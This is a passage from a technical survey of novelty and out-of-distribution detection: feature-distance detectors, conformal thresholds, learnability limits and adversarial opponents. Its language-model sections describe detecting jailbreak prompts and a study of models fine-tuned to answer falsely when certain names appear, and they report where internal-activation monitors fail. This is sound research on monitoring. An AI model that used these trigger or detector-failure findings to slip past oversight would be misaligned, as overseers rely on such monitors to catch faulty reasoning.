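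Ding and colleagues (2025) defend likelihood-based detection in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They estimated the density of features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, and matched leading detection methods. This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from working with raw images. Using these features also makes the detector depend on what the pretrained network learned to distinguish, a dependence that Hayashi and colleagues objected to in one-class tests.

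## Using a deployed model's internal features as the stored pattern

A system that needs a novelty detector often already contains a trained network, which computes features for every input it handles. Many recent image detectors reuse those features. The builder runs a set of normal inputs through the deployed network and stores a summary of their features. The detector then flags any input whose features are far from that summary. This doesn't change the network, so it works even when the builder lacks the resources to retrain it.

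The features usually come from the layer just before the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. The choice of layer affects the result. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) describes a common remedy of combining several layers and setting their weights using known outliers. It warns that the weights may suit only those outliers.

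### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018. It fits one Gaussian to each class of normal data and gives them all the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. If φ(x) is the feature vector of input x and μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c, the novelty score is

s(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

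This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

Suppose a network has only two features and two classes, with cats centred on (2, 2) and dogs on (6, 2). Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. An input that differs from a class mean by a on the first feature and b on the second then has a squared distance of

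(a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36.

| Features of the input | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1.1 | 41.1 | 1.1 |
| (3, 1) | 10.0 | 14.4 | 10.0 |

Both inputs are a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the cat mean, but only the first follows the usual relation between the two features. If the features are Gaussian, 5% of cats have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 5.99 from the mean. A threshold of 5.99 accepts the first input and flags the second. This is a false alarm if the second input is a hairless cat and the normal set contains only furry ones.

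*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which applies the method to tissue images from drug-safety studies, recommends Mahalanobis distance over ordinary distance because it accounts for such correlations. Accounting for them doesn't always improve detection. Li and colleagues took the ImageNet features of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats every direction alike. The Gaussians fitted the normal data progressively worse, but detection of foreign images kept improving. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives most weight to the directions in which normal features vary least, and foreign inputs don't necessarily stand out in those directions.

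The assumption of Gaussian classes with equal covariance can also fail badly. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of photographs outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The Mahalanobis detector performed worse with features from the more accurate classifier. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it missed 58.2% of these images using the classifier with 87.1% accuracy and 31.3% using the one with 84.5%.

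Müller and Hein traced the problem to the length of the feature vectors. In the more accurate network, average length differed widely between classes, and images with short vectors received low novelty scores even when they were unfamiliar. A plain black image often activates a network only weakly, so it produces a short vector and can pass as normal.

To fix this, they divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This gave consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet models, and the best combination missed 18.4% of NINCO. However, the detector can no longer distinguish inputs whose feature vectors differ only in length.

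### Nearest neighbours and activation ranges

In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed a detector that requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the normal feature vectors themselves, scaled to length 1. The novelty score is the distance from a new input's vector to its k-th nearest stored vector. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) groups this detector with the Mahalanobis detector because both rely on normal inputs clustering tightly and foreign ones lying farther away.

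The choice of k matters when the normal set is imperfect. Suppose an input's three nearest stored vectors lie at distances 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. With k = 1 the score is 0.1, and with k = 3 it is 0.8. If the nearest vector came from a fault that slipped into the normal set, the larger k prevents that one mistake from hiding another fault of the same kind. But if it came from a rare but acceptable kind of input with few stored examples, the larger k causes a false alarm.

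The other drawback of nearest neighbours is storage. For ImageNet's more than a million training images, at 1,024 features each, the detector must store over a billion numbers. A Mahalanobis detector stores 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, about two million numbers. *ReMaD* (2026) rules out nearest neighbours for its own purposes partly because comparing each input with individual stored examples takes a lot of computation.

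Activation-range monitors, which researchers developed around 2019 and 2020, store even less. The simplest kind stores each neuron's lowest and highest values on normal data and flags any input that takes a neuron outside its range. These ranges form a box in feature space. Builders often divide the normal features into clusters first and give each cluster its own box. A box doesn't capture how features vary together. If the cats' two features each ranged from 0 to 4, the box would accept the input at (3, 1), which the Mahalanobis detector flagged.

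Dario and colleagues tested a box monitor on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They built the boxes only from features of correct detections, so "normal" meant inputs that the network had handled well. On 2,212 simulated test images from 79 other runways, the network made an error on 20.2%. The monitor correctly rejected 4.0% of all images and wrongly rejected another 6.6%, which the network had read correctly. It caught about a fifth of the errors, and about 60% of its alarms were false.

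A cruder monitor, which checked only four properties of the image such as brightness and saturation, caught about as many errors as the box monitor but wrongly rejected 15.0% of images. Under the heaviest noise that Dario and colleagues added to the images, the network failed on 81.6% of them, and the box monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The cruder monitor rejected every image. Dario and colleagues attribute the box monitor's weakness to its reliance on the network, since anything that disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor.

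### How these detectors rank in 2025 and 2026

Mahalanobis distance on scaled features is among the strongest choices for large image classifiers, but its lead is small and its error rate can be high. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. For six of eight classifiers, the detector that missed the fewest of these photographs was either the scaled Mahalanobis distance or a variant that subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Nearest neighbours was not the best detector for any of the eight.

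At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best combination of classifier and detector still missed 64.4% of these photographs. For that classifier, the best detector beat the second-best by only 2.8 percentage points.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found less consistent rankings on smaller image collections. They compared 22 scores, though not plain nearest neighbours. On a convolutional network trained from scratch, scores based on logits did best when the foreign images resembled the normal ones, and scores based on the geometry of the features caught up as the resemblance decreased. On fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer type of network, the best scores often came from methods that measure how badly a feature vector fits the main directions of normal variation. Scaling the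 features improved the Mahalanobis detector in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network, but rarely brought it into the leading group. On ImageNet, it came first in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other score.

How a network was trained can change which detectors work best on it, even when its design and data stay the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. No detector was best for all of them. An operator who retrains a network should therefore test its detector again, even if the normal set hasn't changed.

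Results outside photography are scattered. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance beat output-based detectors on brain recordings disturbed in three ways, including by shuffling the channels.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would work well from the geometry of the training features alone, so that a builder could choose one without foreign data. They fitted their predictor on one convolutional design and applied it to another, where it recommended about eight of the 22 detectors for each network. The gap between the best detector on that shortlist and the best available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. But this measure counts only the best detector on the shortlist, which a builder can't identify without foreign data. On 47 ImageNet models, a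 random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

### Atypical features and foreign sources

Li and colleagues object that a feature-distance detector measures whether an input produces unusual features, while the operator wants to know whether the input came from a different source. Training rewards a classifier only for separating the classes it knows, so it may discard whatever distinguishes a foreign input from those classes. In the experiment described earlier, for example, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks could barely separate dogs from cats.

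Li and colleagues divided the resulting errors into two kinds. To estimate how often normal and foreign features are indistinguishable, they trained a linear classifier on both, using features from four networks trained on ImageNet. Someone building a real detector couldn't do this, because they wouldn't have the foreign inputs in advance. The classifier still couldn't cleanly separate the harder foreign images from normal ones. Even with a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better, so the figure is an estimate of the lost information.

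The other kind of error arises when the features contain the difference but the detector gives too much weight to irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used foreign images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, then applied Mahalanobis distance to those alone, which raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one foreign collection made detection worse on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals, so a builder can't choose the right directions without knowing what kind of foreign images to expect.

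Using the network's class probabilities instead of its features does not avoid the problem. A normal photograph that shows objects from several classes can leave the network uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with foreign ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Confidence barely separated pictures of striped textures, which are foreign to ImageNet, from normal images. Across 14 models and three foreign collections, a detector based on the highest class probability missed an average of 66.5% of foreign images at a 5% false alarm rate.

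A common attempt to improve on this is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so it would vanish with enough normal data even though foreign inputs would still exist. In their small experiment with a related method, detection got worse as the normal set grew.

Their argument shows that these detectors can fail, but how often they do depends on how close the foreign inputs are to the classifier's known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues took the most accurate of their eight classifiers and chose the best detector for each foreign collection. At a 5% false alarm rate, the chosen detectors missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of NINCO and 65.0% of the mislabelled ImageNet photographs. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best detector required the foreign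 images. Still, they suggest that feature distance can protect an image classifier against images very different from its known classes, but offers little protection against closely related ones.

### Pretrained features and training on outliers

The network in the dog experiment may have learned too little. Pretraining on many kinds of image can teach a network more distinctions, and Li and colleagues agree that this usually helps. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of classifiers with similar designs and accuracy, one with general pretraining and the other trained only on the task. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours tended to do best on the pretrained networks. Output-based scores came closer to the best methods on the networks trained only on the task.

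Pretraining helps only if the network learned the distinction needed later. As in the one-class tests described earlier, some published gains come from networks that had already trained on the kinds of image treated as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that ImageNet-OOD, a popular collection of unfamiliar test images, is drawn from the larger ImageNet-21K. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K scored much better on that test with almost no gain in ordinary accuracy. Large-scale pretraining also leaves close cases unsolved. The detector that missed 64.4% of the mislabelled photographs used a network with 6.7 billion parameters, pretrained on a very large image collection.

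Another response is outlier exposure, which some of the one-class detectors in the previous section also used. Here it trains a classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of foreign images. When Li and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, detection improved on most foreign collections but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. The training also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered or corrupted images by more than 10%.

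Adding an explicit "something else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Both methods assume that future foreign inputs will resemble the chosen examples. That may be reasonable for a factory with a short list of common defects. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic for driving, where the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

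Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much such advance knowledge helps. They used models that match images to written labels, and flagged an image when it matched a list of foreign names better than the names of ImageNet's classes. At a 5% false alarm rate, this method missed an average of 74.6% of the mislabelled photographs when the foreign names came from a general dictionary, 58.6% when a language model suggested names of close relatives of each class, and 13.8% when the list contained the correct names of the foreign objects. The features evidently contained most of the needed information, but the detector lacked a description of the foreign objects.

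### What counts as normal text

A general language model has no fixed list of classes, and its training text covers so many subjects that hardly any prompt is unfamiliar in the way a picture of a frog is to a cat-and-dog classifier. The operator therefore has to choose a narrower definition of "normal", and that choice affects which prompts the detector flags.

A detector can treat as normal only the kinds of text that a particular service expects. An airline's booking assistant could then flag a question about chemistry, but it might also flag a passenger asking whether a chemical is allowed on board. Li and colleagues tested a detector of this general kind on BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The normal set covered many types of writing, and the foreign set used sentences from image captions. At a 5% false alarm rate, detectors based on the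 model's outputs missed at least 95% of the foreign pairs. It is less clear whether those misses matter, because the task was the same in both sets and an alarm would be useful only if BART also made more mistakes on captions.

An operator can instead define "normal" as anything that people write without trying to manipulate the model. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) fits a Mahalanobis detector to internal features of such prompts, including openly harmful requests, and reports good detection of several types of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

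Judging the generated text is harder because a false answer can look just like a true one. Suppose a language model writes a daily report on whether a pump is healthy, normally based on pressure readings. One day it outputs "healthy" because a trusted engineer's name appears in the maintenance log. The model has computed its answer differently, but the answer reads the same as on any other day, and the prompt may look ordinary too.

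### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In a November 2022 post titled *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed flagging cases where a model produces an answer for unusual reasons, without first having to understand all of its reasoning. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.) The builder records the model's internal activity on trusted examples and treats large departures from that activity as a warning, so nobody has to guess in advance what might trigger the unusual behaviour.

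Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with two known ways of answering. They fine-tuned two fairly small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about arithmetic, populations, sentiment and other subjects. The models were trained to give the true answer when the prompt contained the name Alice or a similar name, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained Bob or a similar name.

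The detectors trained only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones, and a detector had to give the Bob cases higher scores. This split tests for false alarms on unseen normal inputs, because the Alice cases in the test differ from the training examples. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether Alice was present. Adding names often made detection much harder, and made it easier only on modular addition.

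Averaged over tasks, Mahalanobis distance on the models' internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. The local outlier factor, described in the previous section, reached 0.85 and 0.76. These averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table shows four of them, with the average over all detectors and the best result:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
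|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The "best" columns overstate what a builder could achieve, because picking the best detector requires knowing which cases were anomalous. The population task was also flawed, because the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even normal test cases differed sharply from the training examples. That may explain the poor results on Llama, though detectors on Mistral did well despite the same shift. The detectors failed more clearly on the sentiment task, where most did no better than chance even though the models had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names.

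Some detectors came closer to Christiano's proposal by estimating how much each part of the network affected the final answer. They did worse overall than detectors based on activations alone, although they sometimes picked up a weak signal where the others found none. Simple combinations of the two kinds brought no improvement. The activation-based detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The results for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so if one fails on a task, switching to the other is unlikely to help.

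The detectors worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.83 on these cases and 0.79 when the answers differed. This is encouraging because checking the answer alone could not have found these cases. But fine-tuning had taught the models to treat the two groups of names differently, so the detectors may have detected the type of name rather than the faulty reasoning. A real deployment may have no such marker.

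Detection was generally worse on Llama, the more capable model. Two models are too few to show that detection worsens with capability, and Llama had also learned the faulty behaviour less strongly on some tasks. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these detectors may be useful where the stakes are low and an operator can collect unusual cases over time. To test this, they also gave some detectors the unlabelled test data, and the best of these reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. When the stakes are high, the operator has to catch the first anomaly without such data, and Johnston and colleagues think this will require better detectors and more realistic tests.

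## Setting the alarm threshold and knowing what is guaranteed

An operator has to choose a threshold before using a detector. Operators usually decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then find the threshold that produces that many on normal data.

### Calibrating on held-out normal data

The builder must set the threshold on normal inputs kept out of training. A nearest-neighbour detector, for instance, would match each training example to its own stored copy, at a distance of zero. A threshold set on those distances would also be zero, and almost every new input would exceed it.

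Thomas and colleagues give a second reason to move the threshold of a one-class support vector machine instead of adjusting ν. Each value of ν requires a new fit, and the resulting regions need not be nested, so an input could raise an alarm under one setting and pass under a stricter one. Lowering the threshold on a single scoring function can only add alarms. Thomas and colleagues also repeat the random split into training and held-out data several times and combine the resulting models, because a single split can be unrepresentative by chance.

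Conformal calibration makes the choice of threshold exact. The builder scores n held-out normal inputs, the calibration set, and gives each new input x a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means few normal inputs look as novel as the new input. To aim for a false alarm rate of α, the operator raises an alarm whenever p(x) ≤ α. If three of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, p is 4/100, which triggers an alarm at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

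*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains what this guarantees. Suppose the new input is normal and exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 100 inputs is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank from first to hundredth. The p-value is 0.05 or less only if the score ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%, and ties can only lower that probability. The guarantee doesn't depend on the detector or the shape of the normal data, so it holds for a large neural network as well as for a circle around forty pump readings.

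With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). An operator who wants a 1% false alarm rate therefore needs at least 99 calibration inputs, and one who wants 0.1% needs at least 999. With only 50, a detector set to a 1% false alarm rate would never raise an alarm.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these calculations, adds that the scoring rule must stay fixed while it scores the calibration and test inputs. A builder who tries ten versions of a detector and keeps the one that performs best on the calibration set breaks this condition and needs fresh normal data to calibrate that version.

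### The luck of the calibration set

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn, but the builder has only one. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the detector flags any input that scores above all 99. Its true false alarm rate exceeds 2% if none of the 99 falls in the top 2% of normal scores, which has probability 0.98⁹⁹, or 14%. With 999 inputs, the true rate varies less, and it falls between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine calibration sets in ten.

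An operator who wants assurance about one particular detector can set a higher threshold. Suppose the builder collects 299 calibration inputs and flags only inputs that score above all of them. The true false alarm rate exceeds 1% only if none of the 299 fell in the top 1% of normal scores, and the probability of that is just under 5%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%. Bates and colleagues extend this kind of assurance to every threshold at once. With 299 inputs, the higher threshold brings the average false alarm rate down to 0.33%, but it also lets more foreign inputs through.

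An unlucky calibration set also affects every input the detector checks, so the p-values are not independent of one another. This matters if the operator pools them to test whether a batch contains any foreign inputs, because Fisher's test, a standard way of pooling p-values, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues showed that, for large sets with three test inputs to every calibration input, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly reports a foreign input in 20.5% of entirely normal batches. They also give a corrected cut-off.

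### When the calibration set is incomplete

Exchangeability fails when the calibration set leaves out some kinds of normal input. The Good-Turing estimate put 1.2% of future normal inputs in kinds missing from a log of 10,000. Suppose an engineer trains a detector on that log, collects a separate calibration set, and deletes every input of an unfamiliar kind as a presumed outlier. The threshold then gives a 1% false alarm rate on the familiar 98.8% of normal inputs. If the detector flags all the others, the overall rate is

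0.012 + 0.988 × 0.01 = 0.0219,

or about 2.2%, more than twice the nominal figure.

If the engineer had kept the odd inputs, about 1.2% of the calibration set would have been unfamiliar kinds of input. Their high scores would have raised the threshold and kept the average false alarm rate at 1%. The detector would then have accepted some unfamiliar normal inputs, along with any foreign inputs that scored no higher than those. So a representative calibration set keeps the guaranteed false alarm rate even when the training data are incomplete, but the detector misses more foreign inputs as a result.

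Calibration cannot correct for normal conditions missing from the recorded data. If the training and calibration data both come from the summer log, even a carefully calibrated detector can flag nearly a third of January's normal inputs.

Reweighting can correct a change in the mix of conditions. If night driving makes up 10% of the calibration set but 40% of winter traffic, each night-time score can get a weight of 4 and each daytime score a weight of 2/3. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) reviews this method and its drawbacks. The builder usually has to estimate the weights, and errors in them weaken the guarantee. A few heavily weighted calibration inputs with high scores can also make it hard for any foreign input to get a small p-value. Reweighting can't help with snow if the calibration set contains none, because there are no snow scores to weight.

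### When foreign inputs are rare

Even when a detector meets its target false alarm rate, nearly all of its alarms can be false. For example, if a system receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them foreign, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs and 95 of the foreign ones. Only 0.94% of its 10,094 daily alarms are real. If unseen normal inputs raise the false alarm rate to 2.2%, the operator gets nearly 22,000 false alarms a day, and only about 0.4% of all alarms are real.

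For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 normal inputs, even if the detection rate stayed at 95%. The detection rate would probably fall too, since more unfamiliar inputs would score below a higher threshold. Calibrating the threshold for such a low false alarm rate also takes more than 10,000 held-out normal inputs.

In simulations, Hennhöfer and Preisach found that setups with the same AUROC could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of foreign inputs they caught, because they catch a foreign input only if it scores above nearly all the normal ones.

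An operator can also use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the average share of alarms that are false at or below a chosen level q. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds even when all the p-values are computed from the same calibration set.

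The procedure can meet its target by flagging nothing, and it often does when it has too little calibration data. Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and q = 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, and qk/m reaches it only when k is at least 10, so the procedure flags either at least 10 inputs or none. If the batch contains five foreign inputs that all score higher than any normal input could, the procedure catches only 3.1% of them on average, because it also needs several normal inputs to score unusually high in the same batch. With ten, it catches them all.

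By the same arithmetic, if a day's batch of a million inputs contained 100 foreign ones, the procedure would need 99,999 calibration inputs before those 100 alone could trigger it. Because the method has to wait for the whole batch's p-values, it suits a fraud team reviewing yesterday's payments but not a car approaching a closed lane.

### Why some foreign inputs defeat any fixed detector

Conformal calibration does not guarantee any particular detection rate. A detector that scored inputs at random could be calibrated to flag 1% of normal inputs, but it would also flag only 1% of foreign ones. Detection depends on where the foreign inputs fall, and Seleznova and colleagues prove that any fixed detector fails on some choice of foreign inputs.

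Let A be the set of inputs that the detector flags, P the distribution of normal inputs and Q the distribution of foreign ones. The false alarm rate is P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A). If a test draws equally from both, the probability of an error is

½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)).

For any Q with Q(A) ≤ P(A), such as one that produces only inputs the detector accepts, the error is at least ½, which is no better than tossing a coin.

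Such a Q can arise from an ordinary fault. The pump detector that accepts every reading within 1.5 of (3, 3) would never raise an alarm if a fault froze both sensors at 3. A detector that compared successive readings would catch this fault, but by the theorem it would fail on some other fault.

In the theorem, Q can depend on the detector, but a fault such as a cracked valve doesn't depend on how the alarm was built. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against every possible fault, but it doesn't show that detectors usually fail. Seleznova and colleagues respond by redefining the task so that the detector should flag only inputs outside the support of P, roughly the region where normal inputs can occur. The right answer for each input then no longer depends on Q, and the frozen sensors are no longer among the faults the detector is meant to catch. The builder still has to learn the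 region of normal inputs from a finite sample.

### Can a builder learn the boundary from normal data?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when more normal data would eventually produce a good detector. They fix a class of detectors and a collection of possible pairs of normal and foreign distributions. They call detection learnable if a single training procedure, given more and more normal data, approaches the lowest error any detector in the class can achieve, for every pair in the collection and whatever share of inputs is foreign.

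It is not learnable if the two distributions overlap in any of the pairs and the class includes detectors that make no errors on normal inputs alone and others that make none on foreign inputs alone. Accepting everything and flagging everything meet those two requirements. The reason is that the training data contain no information about the share of foreign inputs, a. The trained detector is the same whatever a is, so its error,

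(1 − a) × false alarm rate + a × miss rate,

is a straight line when plotted against a. The lowest possible error is zero when a is 0, because the detector can accept everything, and approaches zero as a approaches 1, because it can flag everything. In between, overlap makes some errors unavoidable. A straight line close to zero at both ends is close to zero all the way along, so it can't follow a curve that rises in the middle.

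A follow-up by Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends the results to AUROC, which doesn't depend on a. Overlap is still a problem because different faults require different rankings. Suppose a healthy machine gives readings A and B equally often. A detector that scores A as more novel than B has an AUROC of 0.75 against a fault that always gives A, but 0.25 against a fault that always gives B. The builder can't learn from normal data which fault to expect.

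In the 2022 paper, Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible pictures has more than 7,000 digits. A guarantee of success after enough data is no help at that scale.

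Fang and colleagues found a more favourable result for foreign inputs that lie at least some fixed distance from all normal ones: in a bounded space, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches perfect detection as the normal set grows. This agrees with the image results in the previous section, where feature distance worked well on plant photographs and badly on close relatives of the known classes. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

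### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found more cases where detection is possible, partly by relaxing the definition of learnability. They call detection uniformly learnable if one sample size is enough for every pair of distributions in the collection. It is non-uniformly learnable if the procedure always stops with a good detector but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

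| Assumption | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and normal or foreign density smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The same, and normal inputs have a density | Yes | No |

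Without a gap or smoothness, we can't tell from a finite sample whether the points between its members are normal. If the stored readings include 3.1 and 3.2, a reading of 3.15 might be normal, or it might be the value that a certain fault always produces. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no training procedure can keep its expected error below a(1 − a) for every non-overlapping pair, where a is the fraction of inputs that are foreign. If 10% of inputs are foreign, this bound is 9%, barely better than the 10% error from never raising an alarm.

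The threshold is easy to set if foreign inputs are known to lie more than a distance τ from all normal ones. The detector can accept every input within τ of a stored normal example and flag the rest. It then never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as more normal examples are stored.

Smoothness works in a similar way. The technical condition, Hölder continuity, says that a density f can't change faster than a fixed rate:

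|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × ‖x − y‖^γ,

where the builder knows C and γ. If the foreign density is smooth and equals zero at every normal example, it must also be small close by. A small enough ball around each example therefore lets in few foreign inputs. If it is the normal density that is smooth, the detector can estimate it and accept the regions where it is clearly above zero. This covers cases where normal and foreign inputs touch without overlapping, which a gap would rule out.

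If the normal region is convex, another simple detector accepts any input that lies between stored normal examples. This can fail when most normal inputs lie on the rim of a disc. Straight lines between points on the rim pass through the inside of the disc, so the detector flags nearly every new point on the rim, however many rim points it has stored. This can't happen if the normal inputs have a probability density, because the infinitely thin rim then has zero probability.

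The amount of data needed can still be impractically large. Suppose normal inputs have 41 fields and fill a cube whose sides are ten times the gap τ. Covering the cube with balls of radius τ would take at least 7 × 10⁴⁹ stored examples, because balls have so little volume in 41 dimensions. Real data usually occupy far less of the space, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that favourable properties like this may explain why practical detectors do better than the theory predicts.

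All these results also assume that the stored examples are drawn independently from the full distribution of normal inputs. A log from one season does not meet this assumption.

### An opponent who chooses the foreign inputs

An attacker can choose which foreign inputs to send, so the worst case is realistic. In the game that El-Yaniv and Nisenson study, an unrestricted opponent who knows the detector defeats any fixed rule completely by sending only inputs that the rule accepts. The builder's best response is to raise alarms at random, giving every input that normal users can produce a probability δ of being flagged, where δ is the permitted false alarm rate. With δ = 1%, the opponent gets through 99% of the time. El-Yaniv and Nisenson call this rule practically worthless.

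They then examine the assumption behind most one-class methods, that the detector should flag the rarest normal inputs. Suppose legitimate users of a system behave in three ways, with probabilities of 6%, 9% and 85%. If the builder may flag at most 10% of legitimate behaviour, the detector can flag the first or the second, but not both. An intruder who has watched the users might choose the same three behaviours with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 97%. Flagging the rarest behaviour would then catch 1% of the intruder's attempts, while flagging the second would catch 2%. Flagging rare inputs is the best fixed rule only against opponents with wider options, roughly those who could switch to a rarer behaviour whenever they could use a common one.

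To make the game useful, El-Yaniv and Nisenson require the opponent's distribution Q to differ from the normal distribution P by a minimum amount Λ. One measure they use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ),

which is large when the opponent often does things that normal users rarely do. The opponent's best strategy then needs at most two kinds of input. In the two-input case, a common one gets past the detector and a rare one satisfies the requirement to be different.

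Against this opponent, flagging the rarest inputs is the best fixed rule, but a randomised rule can do better. El-Yaniv and Nisenson compared the two on simulated distributions with 50 possible inputs and a 5% false alarm rate. Neither rule worked when Λ was small. As Λ grew, the randomised rule missed significantly fewer attacks, until Λ was large enough that the fixed rule did equally well. Randomising makes sense for spot checks on logins. It would be harder to justify in a vehicle, because the same hazard would trigger a stop on some days and not on others.

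### Which assumptions a builder can check

The builder can check some conditions from records alone: whether anyone changed the scoring rule after calibration, whether the calibration inputs came from separate trips or consecutive frames, and whether anyone deleted unusual ones. Simple arithmetic gives the number of calibration inputs needed for a given false alarm rate.

Exchangeability can be partly tested once the detector is running. Because foreign inputs are usually rare, the overall alarm rate should be close to the nominal false alarm rate. With α = 1% and 999 calibration inputs, the next 10,000 independent inputs should produce between about 50 and 160 alarms nine times out of ten. A count in this range is evidence of exchangeability only for the period it covers. A count of 220 would be a warning, but somebody would have to inspect the flagged inputs to learn whether they were foreign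 or were normal inputs of a kind missing from the calibration set.

For a few sensors, engineers can often state the maximum size of the normal region from physical limits. The smoothness of the normal density is harder to establish, because the builder needs to know C and γ in advance and can't tell from a sample whether the density has a sharp spike between the sampled points.

The claim that foreign inputs differ from normal data is easier to disprove than to confirm. One attack with the same 49-bit connection record as an ordinary session proves that the two overlap, at least in the fields the detector sees. Features inside a network can also overlap, as those of dogs and cats did in Li's experiment. A builder can measure the gap between normal data and the foreign examples already collected, but the next kind of fault may lie closer. Normal data contain no evidence about the minimum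 difference Λ, because it is a restriction on the foreign inputs.

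## Testing on unfamiliar and hostile inputs

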